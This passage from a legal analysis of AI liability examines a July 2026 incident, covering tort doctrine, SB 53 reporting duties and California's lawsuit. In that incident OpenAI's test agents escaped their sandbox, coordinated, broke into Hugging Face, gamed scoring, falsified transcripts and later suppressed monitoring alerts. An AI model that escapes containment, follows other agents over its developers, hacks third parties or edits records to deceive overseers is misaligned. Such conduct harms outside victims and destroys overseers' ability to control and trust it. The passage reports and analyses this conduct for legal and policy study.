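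The scheme depends on near misses. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 of them for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. He estimates that loss at $10 billion, which makes the ceiling $10 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the ceiling falls to $100 billion, and Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that some catastrophes may give no warning. He also accepts that companies might learn to prevent the embarrassing small failures without making the large ones less likely. He relies on the elasticity to discourage this, so the scheme depends even more on a number that nobody yet knows how to measure.

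### Due process and punitive damages

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a developer that took reasonable care has shown neither. Weil would drop that requirement because the award he proposes is meant to correct an incentive, not to express disapproval. State courts could make the change themselves, but he expects it would take legislation.

Constitutional limits on punitive damages are a harder obstacle. In another of Weil's examples, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a dangerous drug trial. Each loses $100,000 and receives $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times as much. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the victim's loss would satisfy due process. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish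 a defendant directly for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit. Nearly all of Weil's award relates to people outside the lawsuit, most of whom were never injured. He replies that some precedents allow high multiples, and that a statute would give developers the fair warning due process requires. A statute would help provide that warning, but it could not overrule *Philip Morris*.

Insurance complicates the plan further. Weil wants developers to buy liability cover in proportion to their models' dangerous capabilities, so that a cautious insurer has a say before release. But some states, including California and New York, do not allow insurance against punitive damages. ISO's January 2026 filing, which introduced the generative AI exclusions, also added an exclusion for punitive damages. An insurer that used this exclusion would have no reason to worry about the catastrophe Weil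 wants it to worry about.

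## One incident sorted by every scheme

Weil's proposal for punitive damages depends on near misses, and example (a) is based on a real one. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, but nobody was hurt. The attack looks like the clearest case yet of a harm that only capable models can cause, but Hugging Face would recover nothing under several of the rules discussed so far. California and OpenAI disagree about whether ordinary care would have prevented the attack, and strict liability depends largely on that question.

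### The attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to see their full abilities, and it ran them in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and looked for ways to cheat on the test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

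Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the credentials, brought in forensic specialists and informed the police. It found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and it did not say how much the work cost. The agents also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

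Other victims lost less. OpenAI reports that agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and stored files in someone's account at another service. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems.

In its complaint, California says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says instead that one of its own alerts started an investigation on 19 July, which led to Hugging Face the next day. On either account, Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

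### Training, testing or internal use

The attack happened during a test, and most of the agents' activity came from a research model that OpenAI used internally and never meant to release. That makes it internal use rather than deployment, which California law defines as making a model available to a third party.

But the behavior began in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the agents' unauthorized messages to training runs in May and June. OpenAI also found that one run had reinforced increasingly complex cheating, which may have made the model more likely to try similar things in July. A court applying a rule about "training" could therefore include the attack if it considered where the behavior came from, or exclude it if it considered only what OpenAI was doing at the time. A legislature that wants to cover such attacks should name internal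 use in the statute.

The rule should also cover released models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, played a smaller part in the same attack, running with fewer safeguards than customers get. If the rule covered only unreleased models, Hugging Face would have to prove which model did which damage.

### Misalignment and poor security

OpenAI blames both misalignment and a gap in its monitoring. It lists four patterns of misalignment: cheating for a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It also admits that these tests lacked the monitoring it used elsewhere.

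The agents' records make it hard to call the attack a mistake. METR found that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI quotes one agent that wrote it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" but carried on after another agent told it to go ahead. Some agents refused to take part. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, an agent is misaligned if it causes harm that it knows its developer does not want.

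METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026), said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Many of the agents had unsolvable tasks. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

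This evidence has limits. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate and had the right to redact the report, although METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts. The agents under investigation had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, all on a small scale. A plaintiff trying to prove what an agent knew would have to deal with the possibility that the agent had edited the evidence.

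Under strict liability, a court might not have to choose between the two causes. If a tiger escapes through a badly locked gate, its keeper is liable regardless of whether the tiger or the lock was more to blame. Similarly, if the risk is that a capable agent will get out and enter other people's computers, poor security is one of the ways that can happen. But security still matters earlier, when the court decides whether strict liability applies, because it may refuse to call the testing abnormally dangerous if better security would have made it safe.

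### The wrong kind of loss

If a court did hold that testing such models is abnormally dangerous, the attack would be the kind of harm that section 519(2) covers, since it depended on the models' capability and the agents were running in OpenAI's own tests. A court that followed the Alaskan explosives case would not ask whether OpenAI could have predicted the exact method.

Hugging Face could still lose because the doctrine may not cover the kind of harm it suffered. The Third Restatement's rule covers only physical harm, while the agents copied data and made a lot of work for the company's staff. The Second Restatement gives Hugging Face a slightly better argument, since servers are chattels and the company had to rebuild some of them. OpenAI would reply that the machines were undamaged and only needed new software. Porcaro's case for extending the doctrine to computer attacks is strongest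 when an attack leads to physical harm, which this one did not.

Suing for negligence would not fully solve the problem, because negligence law also gives little protection against purely financial loss. If Hugging Face had no valid claim for its own loss, it could not seek Weil's punitive damages either. OpenAI might then pay no damages for the most instructive near miss so far.

OpenAI's other defenses look weaker. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, but section 24(a) bars strict liability claims by people who approach the dangerous activity for a benefit, and Hugging Face sought nothing from the tests. The agents used login details that some Hugging Face users had carelessly left on the public internet, but under section 522 that carelessness would not excuse OpenAI from strict liability.

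### The bills and the insurance exclusion

None of the bills in the table was in force in July, so the results are hypothetical. The European Code applies to its signatories and does not determine who pays.

| Text | Result | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island's H 8052 | OpenAI probably liable | A person who did this would be committing a crime |
| Rhode Island's H 5224 and the New York bill | Uncertain | Copied data may not count as harm in a negligence claim |
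| ARCH Act | Probably no strict liability under its main clause | No deaths or injuries, and no sign of $1 billion in damage |
| Illinois's SB 3444 | No shield for OpenAI | Harm too small |
| EU Code of Practice | Within a named risk | Loss of control |
| CG 40 47 exclusion | Probably makes no difference | The basic policy does not treat data as property |

Rhode Island's human-conduct test suits the attack well. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who thinks the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The jury would hardly need H 8052's presumption about mental state, because the agents wrote down their reasoning. OpenAI also could not rely on the standard of care for people who do the same job, because a security tester who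 broke into an unrelated company to pass an exam would fall below any professional standard.

The bill's exception for users is a problem, though, because it protects the developer when a user's negligence caused the system's conduct, and in an internal test the users are the developer's own staff. Read literally, the exception could let OpenAI escape strict liability by proving that its own engineers were careless. The exception in H 5224 is even stranger. It applies if a user could reasonably have anticipated the conduct, so OpenAI would have a better defense if the attack was more predictable. A court would surely try to avoid these results by reading "user" to mean an outsider, but it would be easier for a drafter to define the word that way in the bill.

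Under the ARCH Act, Hugging Face might argue that its platform is critical infrastructure because so many AI developers depend on it. That is the only category with no numerical threshold, but Hugging Face would also have to show significant disruption, and its public models and datasets were untouched. It could better rely on the clause that declares frontier development abnormally dangerous under the common law. That clause has no size threshold, but Hugging Face would again face the physical-harm rule.

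CG 40 47 would have mattered only if the agents had damaged something tangible, such as a cooling system. W. R. Berkley's exclusion could matter more. If investors sued OpenAI's directors for ignoring warnings, a directors' policy with that exclusion would not cover the claim, because the claim arose from developing AI.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

California's SB 53 requires large developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", normally within 15 days of discovering it. KQED reported in July that the law did not require OpenAI to report this incident, because the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

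The text, which CounselStack reproduces, does not fully support either reason. Three of its four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack fits none of them. The fourth covers "deceptive techniques" that subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It requires a sign of materially increased catastrophic risk but no injury, and it excludes only deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

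The exclusion probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI. The company could argue that a hacking test is meant to elicit attempts to get around defenses, but the agents were supposed to attack practice targets, not the company's own controls.

It is less clear whether the agents used deception. Exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deceptive, but falsifying a transcript is, and METR found that agents had researched how to do it and sometimes succeeded. OpenAI could fairly argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which is not a "control" or "monitoring", although a company also relies on transcripts to find out what its agents have been doing. On the last condition, OpenAI's own statements count against it. It called the attack a "warning shot" and said that capable agents can now take dangerous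 actions that nobody directed.

So OpenAI may have had a duty to report, and the findings METR published in August strengthened the case that it did. LawAI, a legal research institute, was more careful than KQED, writing that OpenAI "arguably" had no such duty. It added that even a mandatory report would have to contain very little.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still thought it was strong. By September he was calling its failure to cover the attack a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

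A broader reporting duty might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's security staff investigated the agents' activity after an alert on 27 June. A 15-day deadline counted from that date would have fallen on 12 July, when agents were already inside Hugging Face. If the 15 days had started in late May, when another team first saw agents on the internet without permission, the state would have known a month before the attack. For that, the law would need to cover escapes that have not yet hurt anyone.

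The gap matters most for incidents that no outsider notices. Hugging Face would have made this incident public whatever OpenAI did. But Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it acknowledged to investigators.

### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He accuses the company of unfair competition, which in California includes unlawful and misleading business practices, and of creating a public nuisance. The complaint does not include claims of negligence or strict liability, and Hugging Face is not a party. No ruling had been reported by early December.

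These claims suit the state because neither depends on physical damage to one victim. California argues that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices and that its testing endangers anyone with a computer on the internet. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change those practices and give up the profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

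*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total might be much larger if the court counted misleading statements to users instead. At $400,000, the court orders would matter far more to OpenAI than the penalties.

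### Two accounts of the same attack

The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight". OpenAI's own timeline gives this account considerable support:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July alert |
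| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents misusing an internal service during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of that service | It made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | No alert that led it to the attack | The agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | It began stopping the tests |

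A negligence lawyer would also quote OpenAI's review of its monitoring. The company says its current system, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the safeguards in ordinary ChatGPT can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

The second figure is less useful than it looks, because OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards to measure what the models could do. Monitoring, however, would not have interfered with that measurement in any obvious way. OpenAI improved its monitors in hindsight, so the one-day figure may overstate their performance, but acting on the June alert did not require better monitors. On these facts, Hugging Face would have a good argument that OpenAI was careless, if it could overcome the legal limits on claims for financial loss.

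OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. That reply helps OpenAI against a negligence claim, because industry practice is evidence of what reasonable care requires, but it supports a strict liability claim, because reasonable care cannot remove a problem that no careful lab can solve.

The reply does not prove that much. Every laboratory could have identified the problem because all of them test carelessly, or because some found it and contained it. When KQED reported in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. The other developers may have had none or not disclosed them.

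California's account has the opposite effect. Its claim that OpenAI lacked proper oversight would seriously weaken a strict liability case, because it implies that proper oversight would have worked, and judges who believe that usually leave the matter to negligence law. Its claim that the attack was foreseeable would not hurt the case, since the Third Restatement also requires a foreseeable risk for strict liability. Hugging Face could plead both negligence and strict liability and wait for the evidence before choosing between them, but it would then be arguing both that OpenAI's precautions were poor and that good ones would not have been enough.

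The best evidence for strict liability comes from after the attack. Boone reports that in early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. California cites both in its complaint as evidence that OpenAI is dangerous, but they also cast doubt on whether monitoring would have been enough in July.

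The admission of more than 80 losses of control fits either theory. A negligence lawyer could use it to show that OpenAI had ample warning, if enough of the incidents came before July, and a strict liability lawyer could use it to show that the danger persists, if enough of them happened despite sound precautions. But the total doesn't show how serious the incidents were or how many tests OpenAI ran, and METR says the company launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments alone. A court would need the rate of escapes before and after the August improvements. A fall almost to zero would suggest carelessness, but if the rate barely changed, Hugging Face would have the evidence that plaintiffs in these cases usually lack. California says OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about the incidents, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.
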